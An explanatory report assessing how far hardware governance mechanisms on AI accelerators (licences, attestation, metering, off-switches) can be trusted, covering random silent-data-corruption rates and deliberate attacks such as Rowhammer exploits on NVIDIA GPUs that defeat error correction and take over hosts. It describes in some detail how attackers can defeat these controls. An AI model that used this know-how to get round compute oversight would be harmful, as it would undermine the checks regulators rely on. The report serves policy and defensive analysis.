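# How far hardware safety and governance mechanisms can be trusted against physical faults and attacks

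## What are these mechanisms, and what would it mean to trust one?

A hardware governance mechanism is a feature in or around a computer chip that lets an outside party, such as a regulator or the manufacturer, verify, limit or stop the chip's use. The chips discussed here are accelerators, which are designed for the arithmetic of training and running AI models, such as the graphics processing units (GPUs) in data centres. Proposals range from a chip that reports its approximate location to one that stops working when its authorisation expires.

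Hardware attracts interest because chips are physical goods. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives the usual reasons: large training runs need buildings and electricity that outsiders can detect, governments can withhold chips, and the number of arithmetic operations is a measurable, if rough, proxy for what a model can do. The mechanisms would also target only a small share of chips. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) reports that data-centre AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023. That paper grew out of an August 2024 workshop of hardware security, machine learning and policy researchers.

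The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and enforcing those rules is the most immediate proposed use of these mechanisms. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes a reported smuggling case in *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024). The smuggler set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 chips from a reseller and installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors. The smuggler then shipped them to China, and nothing in the chips themselves prevented this.

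CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) sketched a design in which every high-performance data-centre AI chip would carry a hardened security module. The module would block the chip from operating unless its firmware (the low-level software that runs the chip) was valid and up to date. Where the rules required a licence, that would also have to be current. A licence here is a signed digital message that authorises a chip to run for a limited time or amount of work, and is unrelated to a government export licence. The report estimated that leading firms could reach adequate hardware security in 18 months to four years.

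### One licensed accelerator, from power-on to shutdown

No accelerator on sale is known to work exactly this way. The sequence combines features of current chips with the licensing scheme that CNAS and O'Gara and colleagues describe.

The root of trust is the part of the chip that runs first when power arrives, and every other security check assumes it is correct. It has to be small and fixed because nothing beneath it can check it. Part of it is usually stored in one-time fuses, microscopic links that the manufacturer can blow but nobody can restore, so the pattern of blown and intact links stores data permanently. Ansari, citing a RAND report, notes that NVIDIA's H100, a widely used data-centre GPU, has cryptographic keys fused into it at manufacture.

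Those keys come in pairs. The holder of a private key can sign a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but cannot produce one. A licensed accelerator stores the public keys of the firmware maker and the licence issuer to check their signatures. These keys are not secret, but nobody must be able to replace them. The accelerator also holds its own private key, which nobody must be able to read, because another device with a copy could impersonate the accelerator.

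Secure boot comes next. It is the start-up process in which a chip runs only software with an approved signature. The root of trust checks the firmware's signature against the stored public key. If the check fails, the chip does not start.

Attestation is a signed statement by a chip about its identity, software or state. The chip takes measurements, for example of its loaded firmware, signs them with its private key and sends them to a verifier, who checks the signature. In NVIDIA's version, a remote service compares the measurements with reference values for an intact GPU. Ideally, the chip takes these measurements inside a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor meant to keep code and data safe from the machine's operator.

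The licence check is an addition to the ordinary security engineering described so far. It is a kind of interlock, a component that lets an operation proceed only while a stated condition holds. O'Gara and colleagues divide it into a licence, a meter and a throttle. The licence states how much work the chip may do. The issuer signs it so that the owner cannot forge one. It names one device so that the owner cannot use it on other chips, and it carries a sequence number so that the chip can refuse a licence it has already used.

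The meter deducts from the allowance as the chip works. It could count arithmetic operations, data moved to memory, energy or clock cycles (the ticks that pace the chip). The workshop paper reports an argument that clock cycles are easy to track and a fair proxy for training work. Current accelerators already count most of these for debugging, but the user can reset the counters, which a governance meter would have to prevent.

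When the allowance runs out, the throttle stops or slows the chip. One scheme in the RAND report, as Ansari describes it, cuts the GPU to 1% of its performance until a new licence arrives.

If the meter lost its count whenever the power went off, a user could restore the full allowance by unplugging the chip. The chip therefore needs a monotonic counter, which can only go up and keeps its value without power. Writing to permanent memory at every tick would be slow and would wear the memory out. O'Gara and colleagues suggest saving the count at intervals, perhaps hourly, and keeping enough charge in a capacitor to save it once more when the power fails. For rare events, such as the activation of a new licence, the chip could burn one fuse each time.

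### Reporting, limiting and stopping

The parts in this sequence serve three different jobs, and much of the confusion in policy debates comes from treating them as one.

Reporting mechanisms give an outside party information about the chip, such as its location, the firmware it runs and how much work it has done. They leave the chip running whatever they report, so they matter only if somebody reads the reports and can act on them. Limiting mechanisms restrict what the chip may do, through licences, caps on total computation or caps on how many chips may work together at high speed. Stopping mechanisms are off-switches that shut a chip down on command or when its authorisation runs out. Limiting and stopping overlap, since a licence that can throttle a chip to zero is an off-switch. The consequences of failure range from a false report that misleads a regulator to a false stop that can take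 down a hospital's computers.

Ansari uses a related division to sort 20 mechanisms into seven for monitoring, six for verification and seven for enforcement, and rates the feasibility of each. "Currently deployable" mechanisms exist as production systems or functional prototypes. "Near-term" mechanisms need engineering but no fundamental research. Those that "require R&D" are technically plausible but lack working prototypes, and "speculative" ones are concepts without a clear route to being built. Some mechanisms get two ratings because a simple version is much closer to deployment than a strong one. The ratings are based on one author's reading of the published literature and take the more cautious view where sources disagreed. Secret work inside chip companies or governments could be further along.

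The table sorts the mechanisms that depend most directly on the chip by job.

| Job | Mechanism | Ansari's rating, April 2026 | In accelerators as of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting | Location checks in software | Near-term | In use; NVIDIA is making them compulsory for some customers |
| Reporting | Attestation on commercial hardware | Near-term | Present |
| Reporting | Attestation that withstands a state with physical access | Requires R&D | Proposed |
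| Reporting | Tamper-resistant metering of computation | Requires R&D | Ordinary counters present, secure meters proposed |
| Limiting | Licences that the hardware enforces | Requires R&D | Proposed |
| Limiting | Caps on chip-to-chip networking, in the chip | Speculative | Proposed |
| Limiting | Training runs that need several parties' signatures | Speculative | Proposed |
| Stopping | Off-switches in the chip | Requires R&D | Proposed |
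| Stopping | Remote disablement | Requires R&D; speculative politically | Proposed |

None of the mechanisms that Ansari rates as currently deployable needs a governance feature inside the chip. They include cloud companies' billing records, power monitoring, analysis of trade data, physical inspection, export controls and cloud companies' ability to cut off customers.

The rating for location verification is already out of date. By September 2026, when Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology published *Tracking AI Chips*, location verification had become a key proposal for export enforcement. At the end of November, NVIDIA made it a condition for some customers. According to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026), "neocloud" providers (younger companies that mainly rent out AI computing) outside the United States will have to use a tool called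 Fleet Intelligence, which verifies the identity and location of NVIDIA products for audits by the US Commerce Department. A year earlier, NVIDIA had presented the service as opt-in software that customers would install mainly to monitor power use, temperature and errors.

NVIDIA opposes building in mechanisms that could stop its chips from working. In its August 2025 statement *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, the company wrote that its GPUs "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". Licensing already has a commercial precedent in Intel, which sells licences that unlock extra functions on some of its chips. However, cheating an AI licence might gain the owner a frontier model, rather than the product feature gained by cheating one of Intel's.

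### Trusted against what, for how long, over how many chips?

Calling a mechanism "trusted" is incomplete without saying under what conditions. A chip may keep correct time for a decade in a server hall but fail within an afternoon when attacked in a laboratory.

An assessment of trust should first specify the cause of failure. A random fault is an unintended error caused by radiation, ageing, a manufacturing defect or operating conditions. Fault injection is the deliberate causing of a hardware error, to test a system or to defeat its protection. Both can produce the same wrong bit in a licence check. But the rate of random faults depends on the hardware and its surroundings, while an attack depends on the attacker's knowledge, equipment and goals, so a figure for one can't be used for the other.

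Time matters because attackers keep learning after a chip leaves the factory. O'Gara and colleagues put an accelerator's typical working life at three years, which they think offers some protection because a new generation can fix the old one's vulnerabilities. Firmware can be updated during those years, but much of what lies below it can't, so if a cryptographic method built into the circuitry turns out to be weak, the hardware has to be replaced. New features also take years to spread. Ansari estimates 18 months to four years for development and another four years for widespread deployment, and chips without the features keep selling in the meantime.

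The number of devices an attacker can compromise matters, and it varies by attack. Some attacks need hours of skilled work on each device, so a regulator who worries about clusters of 100,000 chips may be able to tolerate losing a few. A class break is an attack that, once found, works with little effort on every device of the same design, so a single one can make a mechanism useless. The tolerable number of losses also depends on the mechanism's purpose. If one chip reports a false location, the regulator loses track of only that chip. But if the mechanism caps cluster size, O'Gara and colleagues warn that a few compromised devices could bridge clusters that are supposed to be separate, so the attacker would not have to defeat the rest.

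A mechanism fails open if it allows use when it breaks, and fails closed if it blocks use. Failing open harms the regulator, who may not even notice, while failing closed harms the owner, especially at scale. If each chip's tamper sensor gave a false alarm only once in ten years and shut the chip down each time, a cluster of 100,000 chips would lose about 27 a day. For reporting mechanisms, the direction of failure is partly a policy choice, because somebody has to decide how to treat a missing or late reply. The workshop paper suggests that if a chip replies too slowly to rule out its being in a forbidden country, regulators could simply assume that it is in one.

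### When the owner is the suspect

Most of the security features in today's accelerators protect the user from other people. A cloud customer wants assurance that neither the cloud company's staff nor other tenants can read its data. The company that owns the hardware has a commercial interest in keeping that data private, so it locks and monitors the building. When the chips are used for governance, as O'Gara and colleagues point out, the users themselves could be the attackers, with the chip in their possession, as much time as they like, and probably spare chips to practise on.

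Some hardware already restrains its own owner. CNAS cites the iPhone, which refuses unauthorised applications, and the security modules that multiplayer games use against cheats. But CNAS acknowledges that commercial versions of these technologies are not typically designed to stop a well-resourced attacker with physical access. According to the RAND report, as quoted by Ansari, the H100's features "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack".

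How much this matters depends on the owner, and Ansari sorts the possible attackers into three tiers.

Commercial actors want to avoid licence costs or reporting duties. Their realistic options are mostly attacks on software and logic, such as altering firmware where secure boot is weak, disguising workloads, or exploiting mistakes in the code that validates licences. Existing techniques can in principle deal with these attacks.

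Well-resourced non-state actors in permissive jurisdictions can also use physical attacks selectively. They can buy equipment for side-channel analysis, which infers secrets from a chip's power use or electromagnetic emissions, and for some kinds of fault injection.

States have semiconductor laboratories that can open a chip, probe it and edit its circuits. Ansari considers this economically implausible across thousands of chips and worries more about the supply chain, where a backdoor inserted during design, manufacturing or packaging would affect a whole production run. No single countermeasure gives enough protection there, and *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) also reaches this conclusion.

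The threat depends on how much attackers mind being caught as well as on their resources. CNAS uses this to distinguish between contexts. In minimally adversarial settings, attackers spend little and are very averse to discovery. In covertly adversarial settings, they spend a lot but still want to stay hidden. In openly adversarial settings, they do not care about being caught. A state could fall into any of these categories. A treaty member that cheats in secret and a government running smuggled chips may have equally capable laboratories, but evidence of tampering threatens only the treaty member.

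Tamper-evident hardware shows traces of interference but relies on an inspector to notice and respond. Tamper-resistant hardware makes interference hard, which O'Gara and colleagues define as too expensive for some relevant attackers but not all. Tamper-responding hardware reacts to interference by erasing secrets or disabling the device. Policy papers often use the word "tamper-proof", which is also relative. The workshop paper reserves it for measures that no relevant attacker has the ability and budget to defeat, so a chip could be tamper-proof against a start-up but not against an intelligence service.

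The proposals differ in how much protection they call for. Ansari argues for a standard like that of the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors aim to detect the diversion of nuclear material. Under this standard, cheating should cost commercial and non-state actors more than complying, and states should be unable to cheat without leaving evidence. CNAS would proceed in stages, first adding early licences to exported chips through firmware updates as an extra precaution. Tamper-evident chips would follow for places where occasional inspections are possible, and later generations would move towards tamper-proofing, reducing the need for inspections.

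## How often does the hardware fail on its own?

Accelerators fail often enough that companies training large models expect several interruptions a day. The best-known figure comes from Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,384 NVIDIA H100 GPUs. *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026) reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one per 50,000 GPU-hours. That count includes software and network problems.

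A later Meta job did somewhat better. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day on about 32,000 GPUs, or roughly one per 83,000 GPU-hours if each server holds eight GPUs. Hardware caused 78% of the interruptions. At 100,000 GPUs, the paper estimates one failure every 18 minutes, or one per 30,000 GPU-hours, so the failure rate per chip seems to rise as jobs grow.

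Most of these failures are obvious. The job stops, software restarts it from a saved copy, and somebody replaces the broken part. A dead GPU can't train anything, so a regulator loses little. Silent data corruption, where a chip produces a wrong result without any error signal and carries on working, is more worrying for anyone who relies on the chip to check a licence or sign a report.

### What makes a chip give a wrong answer

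Radiation is the classic cause of spontaneous hardware errors. A particle from a cosmic-ray shower can deposit enough charge in a memory cell to flip a stored bit. Engineers call this a soft error because the cell is undamaged and the next write clears the error. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) notes that radiation causes comparatively little silent corruption on the ground, though it could matter more if companies put data centres in space.

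Manufacturing defects are a bigger problem. Each signal in a chip has to reach its destination before the next clock tick, and a slightly flawed wire or transistor slows some signals. The delay does no harm on a short path, but even a small delay may cause a malfunction on the longest paths, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Silent Data Errors Still Slipping Through The Cracks*. A chip with such a flaw can pass all its factory tests if none of them uses the slow path.

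Designers leave a safety margin for delays, and ageing uses it up. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang et al., 2026) reports when confirmed cases of silent corruption appeared in GPU clusters at the Chinese technology company ByteDance. A quarter appeared during burn-in, the stress testing before a GPU enters service. Another quarter appeared within two months of deployment, another 10% within six months and the remaining 40% at around one year. The vendor's analysis suggested that sustained heavy computation slowly changes the circuits' electrical resistance. Once a GPU started making errors, it usually made more over time.

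Changes in heat, voltage, clock speed or load can each make a marginal circuit fail and then work again, so the errors come and go. In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) paired each of 15 servers that had failed a cloud company's stress tests with a healthy server running the same training calculations. Errors tended to come in bursts separated by long stretches of correct results. On two servers they peaked in the first few steps, probably because starting a run puts more load on the system. Three of the 15 made no errors in the first experiment, despite having failed the stress tests.

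### How many chips are silently wrong?

Meta wrote in July 2025 that silent data corruption occurs in about one device per thousand. The historical figure for soft errors was one per million. Meta's estimate gives a sense of scale, but it can't be converted to an hourly rate because it has no time period.

ByteDance's data can be turned into one. Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, ran a detection system inside the company's training jobs for 35 million GPU-hours. One of its methods uses a property of matrix multiplication, the main operation in training. For matrices A and B and a column of ones, written **1**,

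(AB)**1** = A(B**1**).

The left side adds up each row of the finished product, and the right side gets the same sums through a much shorter calculation that never forms the product. If the two differ by more than the usual rounding error, the system repeats the suspicious part and compares the results bit by bit. Training software already calculates some intermediate results twice to save memory, so a second method stores a short fingerprint of each version and checks that they match.

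The system found 18 incidents on 13 faulty GPUs in 35 million GPU-hours. Only three of the incidents caused a visible training failure. The incident rate was one per 1.9 million GPU-hours, or about one every eight days on a cluster of 10,000 GPUs. Google's estimate for its Gemini models was similar, at one every week or two. The 13 faulty GPUs amount to about three per thousand GPUs per year of continuous use, the same order of magnitude as Meta's estimate.

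The true rate could be higher, because the system checked only a sample of some calculations to keep the slowdown to 0.86%. Other methods found one more faulty GPU outside its coverage. A fleet that nobody monitors would probably do worse, since ByteDance had screened the GPUs beforehand and removed faulty ones as it found them. Incidents fell from 13 in the first half of the deployment to five in the second.

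All of these counts come from circuits doing training arithmetic. A licence check would probably run on a small separate processor that does much simpler work, and its error rate could be quite different.

### What the standard defences leave uncovered

**Error-correcting memory** (ECC) stores extra check bits with each piece of data, typically 8 for every 64. Each check bit records whether a particular group of data bits contains an odd or even number of ones. The groups overlap, so one flipped bit makes a unique combination of checks fail, and the memory can identify the bit and flip it back. The usual design corrects one flipped bit and detects two. Three flipped bits can produce the same pattern of failed checks as one, which makes the memory flip a bit that was correct.

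When an NVIDIA data-centre GPU detects an error it can't correct, it replaces the faulty row of memory with a spare one. Some models can also stop the program that was using the bad data. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) studied 1,168 NVIDIA GPUs at the University of Illinois over 855 days and found that these measures limited the damage in 70.6% of cases. In one case where they failed, memory errors continued for 17 days because nobody was monitoring for them.

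Memory was still over 30 times more reliable than the rest of the GPU hardware in the Illinois study. In Meta's 32,000-GPU job, by contrast, GPU memory was the largest single cause of interruptions, at 22.9%. The two studies cover different fleets and count different events, so it is unsafe to generalise from either about whether memory is more reliable than other GPU hardware.

A more basic gap is that ECC protects data only between being written and being read. If an arithmetic unit calculates a wrong sum, the memory stores that sum with valid check bits. In a licence meter, ECC would protect the stored allowance but not the subtraction that updates it. ECC can also fail to catch errors in the memory it protects. Lei and colleagues traced one incident to a single flipped bit in GPU memory, which ECC should have corrected, but ECC had not reacted.

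In *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026), Tung, Huang and colleagues from NVIDIA and two universities examined what errors in a GPU's logic look like. They used a model that describes every logic gate in two of a data-centre GPU's processing blocks. They forced individual points in the circuit to stay at 0 or 1, as a permanent defect might, and ran 63 small test programs. The work took over three million simulator hours and produced about 25,000 silent corruptions, compared with 28,000 cases in which the hardware reported an error or the program hung.

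About half of the corrupted values were zero. Among the ordinary bit flips, fewer than 40% changed a single bit, whereas studies of ordinary processors had reported 72–98%. Engineers often test software by flipping one random bit at a time. Judging by these results, such tests leave out most of the error patterns that a defective GPU would produce. The study can't show how often defects occur, because the researchers introduced them deliberately.

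**Duplicated processors** can detect errors in calculation as well as in storage. Two processors run the same instructions, and a comparator checks that their outputs match. A mismatch does not identify which processor is at fault, so a system that has to keep running needs a third copy and a majority vote. Tung and colleagues estimate that detection takes twice the hardware and correction takes three times. Few companies would pay for that much extra hardware for a whole GPU, but it is affordable for a small processor that only checks licences.

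Another version needs less hardware because it runs the same calculation twice on one processor. Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *TrainSDC* that a passing fault is unlikely to affect both runs identically. A permanent defect might do so, though the ones at ByteDance were erratic enough that repetition often exposed them. Lei and colleagues found 12 of their 18 incidents by comparing repeated calculations.

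Duplication works only if the copies fail independently. Two processors that share a power supply can fail together, and two that run the same faulty firmware will produce the same wrong answer. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that their diagnostic system, which compares copies of a training job, misses any error that every copy contains. Duplication can also fail because the comparator itself breaks.

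**A watchdog timer** is a counter that resets the system or raises an alarm unless the software restarts it regularly. It is cheap and good at detecting frozen programs. In Meta's 32,000-GPU job, 61 of the interruptions were timeouts of this sort in the software that passes data between GPUs. But a program that keeps running while producing wrong answers will still restart the timer on schedule. Of the 18 silent incidents at ByteDance, 15 caused no visible failure, so a watchdog would not have detected them.

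**Self-tests** run a calculation with a known answer, either at start-up or at intervals. Meta runs one set of tests across its whole fleet every 45 to 60 days, and a lighter set every few days alongside normal work. A fault that appears just after a test can go unnoticed until the next one, and many faults don't appear during tests.

Zheng and colleagues measured what share of ByteDance's confirmed faulty GPUs each test could find. The vendor's diagnostic tools found 30%, the popular GPU-Burn stress test found 20%, and a method that searches for inputs likely to expose faults found 37.5%. Some GPUs failed only in particular operations or for particular ranges of numbers. When the researchers reran the exact workloads that had triggered the alerts, some GPUs failed every time and others about once in 100 million attempts. Error-correction counts, clock speeds and temperatures all looked normal.

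Lei and colleagues found a similar result in a smaller sample, where the vendor's tests caught two of eight faulty machines. Earlier work had put the detection rate at about 70%. Lei and colleagues attribute the lower rate to ByteDance's screening, which had already removed the GPUs that such tests can catch. In another case, a GPU with a known memory fault passed every test after a reboot, but the fault returned a month later.

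These results are less discouraging for a governance mechanism than for training. Training uses a far wider range of operations and numbers than any test can cover, but a licence check does the same few operations every time. A self-test can therefore run the real check on a licence that should pass and on several that should fail. The self-test would still miss faults that depend on temperature or appear very rarely.

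### Counting failures in FIT

Engineers express low failure rates in FIT, short for failures in time. One FIT is one expected failure in a billion device-hours. One chip would take about 114,000 years to run for that many hours, but 100,000 chips together would take 14 months.

Texas Instruments (2021) estimates a failure rate of 19.31 FIT for one of its small automotive chips, counting every kind of random failure in the silicon and the package. Only 3.67 FIT of that comes from failures that would defeat the chip's safety purpose. The table lists this estimate alongside the fleet figures.

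| Event | Approximate FIT per device |
|---|---|
| Interruptions in the Llama 3 run, all causes | 20,000 |
| Interruptions in Meta's 32,000-GPU job, all causes | 12,000 |
| Silent corruption incidents at ByteDance | 510 |
| Failures of the small automotive chip, all kinds | 19 |
| Failures of the small automotive chip that defeat its safety purpose | 4 |

The gap between the top and bottom of the table is a strong reason to keep a safety function small and separate from the rest of the GPU.

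Functional-safety standards set failure-rate limits in FIT. ISO 26262, the standard for road vehicles, grades safety functions from A to D, with D for those whose failure could do the most harm. Texas Instruments (2020) lists a limit of 100 FIT for grades B and C and 10 FIT for grade D. IEC 61508, the general industrial standard, has four levels, and for functions in continuous use it allows up to 1,000 FIT at level 2 and 100 at level 3, although Texas Instruments lists a stricter limit of 10 for level 3.

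Besides a low failure rate, ISO 26262 requires the designer to show that safety mechanisms cover most of the single faults that could be dangerous, with a target of 90% for grade B and 99% for grade D. The automotive chip is well under 10 FIT, but its coverage is only 80.75%, so it would miss the grade B target on its own. The targets apply to the complete system, so a carmaker could make up the difference with monitoring elsewhere.

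The standard sets a separate target for latent faults, which do no harm until something else goes wrong. Grade D requires designers to cover over 90% of them. Renesas, a chipmaker, gives the example of a broken clock monitor. The car runs normally until the clock drifts, and then nothing catches the error. In a chip with a dated licence, the equivalent would be a slow clock that keeps an expired licence valid.

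Most FIT figures for new chips are predictions from standard models of the silicon and package. To confirm with 95% confidence that a rate is below 10 FIT, a manufacturer would need about 300 million device-hours without a failure, or about four months on 100,000 chips. It would also have to be sure of noticing any failure, which is easy if the chip stops working but hard if a fault makes a licence check accept any licence.

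### Ten FIT on a million chips

Suppose that a licence check meets the strictest automotive limit, so that it fails dangerously at 10 FIT. "Dangerously" here means that it fails open. A regulator installs it in a million chips and leaves them running for five years:

1,000,000 chips × 5 years × 8,760 hours × 10 / 1,000,000,000 ≈ 438 failures.

That is 0.04% of the chips. The affected chips would be scattered randomly across the fleet, with about 44 in a cluster of 100,000. Most would belong to owners with valid licences, who would never notice the fault. At the Llama 3 rate, the same million chips would have about 860,000 ordinary interruptions over the same period.

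The 438 do not include chips that fail closed. Designers can often trade one kind of failure for the other. If two independent checks must both approve a licence, and each wrongly approves one time in a million, both will wrongly approve the same one about one time in a trillion. But either check can block a valid licence by itself, so wrongful blocks roughly double. A majority vote among three checks reduces both kinds of failure but requires more hardware.

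Some parts of a chip tend to block use when they fail. A random arithmetic error in a signature check will almost always make a valid signature look invalid, because the chance of it making an invalid one look valid is negligible. In the Illinois study, the weakest hardware component was a processor that takes over management tasks from the server's main processor. Over 99% of its errors left the GPU unusable until someone rebooted the server, and one recovery took 23 hours. A licence checker that failed like this would be safe for the regulator because it wouldn't allow unlicensed use, but it would frustrate owners by blocking legitimate use.

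Faults in other parts can allow use that a mechanism should restrict. Cui and colleagues found that communication errors with the power management unit can leave a GPU unable to change its clock speed. A throttle that works by lowering the clock would then have no effect. However, 82% of these errors led to further faults that nearly always crashed the running job, so few would leave a chip running unthrottled for long. It would also be unwise to let zero mean "permitted" in the stored result of a check, since half of the corrupted values in Tung and colleagues' simulations were zeros. Part of that pattern comes from the test set-up, in which the memory already contained zeros, but choosing a different code takes almost no effort.

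An off-switch may also sit unused for years, and a broken one looks exactly like a working one. At 10 FIT, up to 438 of the million switches would be broken after five years without anyone knowing. If the operator tested every switch once a year and repaired the broken ones, the number broken would peak at about 88 and average 44. A full test requires stopping the chip. Testing everything except that last step is less disruptive but doesn't show that the switch can stop the chip.

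### What reliability engineering can promise

Reliability engineers can ensure that random faults rarely cause a chip to permit use wrongly, if the function that controls use is small and separate, has duplicated logic and is tested regularly. They can also quantify the failure rate, and the car industry's experience suggests that 10 FIT (10 failures per billion hours of operation) is a realistic target. They can't guarantee that no chip in a large fleet will ever fail open, so a treaty or regulation that requires every chip to comply would be unrealistic. Rules about clusters of thousands of chips can tolerate a few hundred scattered failures, provided a handful of failed chips can't unlock the others.

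Both standards leave design mistakes out of their failure rates, as Rajaram (2020) explains, and rely on careful development to prevent them. A bug in the licence-checking firmware would be present in all million chips from the first day, but the calculated rate would still be 10 FIT. The calculation also assumes that faults occur at random, which is no longer true once somebody can flip bits in memory on purpose.

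## Why does reliability against chance say little about an attacker?

A failure rate is an average over accidental faults. When engineers rate a licence check at 10 FIT, they average over every place in the circuit where a fault could strike, every moment it could occur and every chip in the fleet. The rate is low partly because most of those combinations do no harm. An attacker needs only one harmful combination and can try it as often as necessary.

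The RTX A6000, an NVIDIA workstation GPU, has 48 gigabytes of memory, or about 400 billion bits. If a stray particle flips one of them, the chance that it hits any particular bit is about one in 400 billion. An attacker who can choose the bit does not face those odds. The attacker's success depends on whether anyone has found a way to cause the fault, and on how much access and money it takes. These have little to do with how often the fault happens by itself, so a chip that runs for ten years without an error could still be easy to break into.

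### Two checks with one weakness

Two licence checks that are each wrong one time in a million will both be wrong one time in a trillion only if they fail independently.

Real components rarely do, and reliability engineers allow for this with a common-cause fraction, β, which is the share of one component's failures that also take out the other. If each check fails with probability p, then

P(both fail) ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)².

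With p at one in a million and β at a tenth, the first term is one in ten million. The second is less than one in a trillion, so it hardly matters. Two checks are still ten times better than one, but 100,000 times worse than they would be if they failed independently. A third check with the same shared weakness would leave the result at about one in ten million.

The analysis so far covers only accidental failures. An attacker will ignore the nine-tenths of failures that affect one check alone and look for the shared cause. If the attacker can trigger that cause at will, both checks fail together nearly every time, however small p is. Building the two checks differently, with separate power and separately written code, lowers β and also leaves fewer shared weaknesses to exploit. But engineers estimate β from past accidents, so the estimate can't account for a shared weakness that no accident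 has triggered.

### A million tries

Now suppose that an attack on a single check works one time in a million, and that the attacker can try once a second. The chance of at least one success in a million tries is

1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 1 − 1/e ≈ 63%.

Suppose a check has a one-in-a-million chance of failing each time it runs, and an attacker can run it once a second. The attacker has a 63% chance of seeing at least one failure within 11.6 days and a 95% chance within 35 days. Working on 100 chips at once, the attacker reaches 63% in under three hours. An honest owner whose chip runs the check once a day would run it about 1,800 times in five years, with a 0.2% chance of ever seeing the same failure.

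Attackers do better still if they can keep partial progress. At one try per second, opening two one-in-a-million locks at the same moment would take about a trillion tries on average, or 32,000 years. If the first lock stays open while the attacker works on the second, the average falls to two million tries, or 23 days.

The obvious remedy is to limit the number of tries. A chip that locks itself after ten failed attempts gives an attacker about one chance in 100,000 of opening it. That protects a single chip well, but an attacker willing to ruin 100,000 chips could expect to open one. Whether this matters depends on what one success yields, which might be a single unlicensed chip or a secret key that unlocks many others.

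These calculations also assume that the chance of success per try stays fixed. In practice, it rises as attackers learn, and the recent history of bit flips in GPU memory shows how quickly that can happen.

### How a memory fault became an attack

Computer memory stores each bit as a small electric charge in a cell, and the cells sit in tightly packed rows. Accessing one row many times in quick succession can drain charge from neighbouring rows and flip bits there. Yoongu Kim and colleagues described these "disturbance errors" in 2014. The following year, Mark Seaborn and Thomas Dullien at Google showed that a program could cause the flips on purpose and use them to take control of a computer. Security researchers call this Rowhammer. Memory makers have since built in defences, but researchers have repeatedly found ways around them.

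GPUs looked like harder targets because their memory responds more slowly, recharges its cells more often and has undocumented defences. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) reported the first bit flips on a separate GPU card in *GPUHammer*. They tested four memory banks on an A6000, which has at least 192, and found eight flips. They found none on an A100, an older data-centre accelerator, or on an RTX 3080, a gaming card.

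A reliability engineer would consider eight single-bit flips minor, since ECC repairs them. With ECC off, one flip cut an image-recognition model's accuracy from 80% to 0.1%. Lin and colleagues could find out which cells were weak, get another user's model stored there, and pick a bit that makes a number in the model vastly larger. They only needed to be able to run ordinary programs on a GPU that the victim was sharing.

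In April 2026, three teams went from corrupting data to taking over the host, the computer that the GPU is plugged into. *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (Schneier, 2026) describes two of the attacks, GDDRHammer and GeForge, which gave access to all of the host's memory. Both needed the host's IOMMU to be off, as it is by default on many machines. The IOMMU restricts which parts of the host's memory a device such as a GPU can reach.

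The third attack worked with isolation on. In *GPUBreach*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) started from an ordinary user's program and gained full administrator control of the host. Along the way, they read secret cryptographic keys from GPU memory and altered the code of an NVIDIA software library. They told NVIDIA in November 2025, and the company replied that it might update its security notice. Google paid them a $600 reward. heise online's article *GPUBreach* notes that Google has paid $43,000 for serious flaws in its Chrome browser, and infers that Google did not consider the danger very high.

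All of these attacks depended on ECC being off. In August 2026 the Toronto group published an attack that works with ECC on (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026, *GPUThor*). They first measured flips with ECC off, testing four banks on each of four NVIDIA workstation GPU models, and found between 18,000 and 94,000 flips per GPU.

The table compares the five attacks on the A6000, the one model that all of them targeted.

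| Attack | Published | Flips per bank | ECC | Most serious result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | 2025 | 2 | Off | Ruined a model's accuracy |
| GDDRHammer | April 2026 | 95 | Off | Access to all host memory, isolation off |
| GeForge | April 2026 | 2 | Off | Control of the host, isolation off |
| GPUBreach | April 2026 | 6 | Off | Control of the host, isolation on |
| GPUThor | August 2026 | 14,311 with ECC off | On | Control of the host, isolation on |

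The number of bit flips researchers could cause on one GPU model rose about 7,000-fold in roughly a year because they got better at causing them. The GPU's design did not change in that time, and neither did any failure rate an engineer might have calculated for it.

### Why error correction stopped working

Correcting single bit flips works well against random errors because they are rare and scattered, so two seldom land in the same small block of data before the memory has corrected the first. But Rowhammer flips can cluster because one action disturbs many neighbouring cells, just as a common cause can make two checks fail together.

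Clusters of flips were still rare. With ECC off, Lin and colleagues counted roughly 189,000 flips, including 387 pairs that ECC could have detected but not corrected and two triples that it could have missed. A reliability engineer might be pleased with ECC that handles over 99% of flips, but a few hundred exceptions are enough for an attacker.

The researchers then turned ECC on, which they could do only on their own A6000 because the other three GPUs belonged to a cloud provider that did not allow it. Four banks produced 94 errors that ECC detected but could not correct, and one that it silently "corrected" to a wrong value. The silent error was enough to take over the host with memory isolation on. Of the 94 detected errors, 26 were also usable, though only with isolation off. The GPU shut down after each of these, but too late to prevent the takeover. Preparation took about four days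 and the final stage under two minutes. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* (2026) reported that the takeover worked on all four models with ECC on, but the paper demonstrates it only on the A6000.

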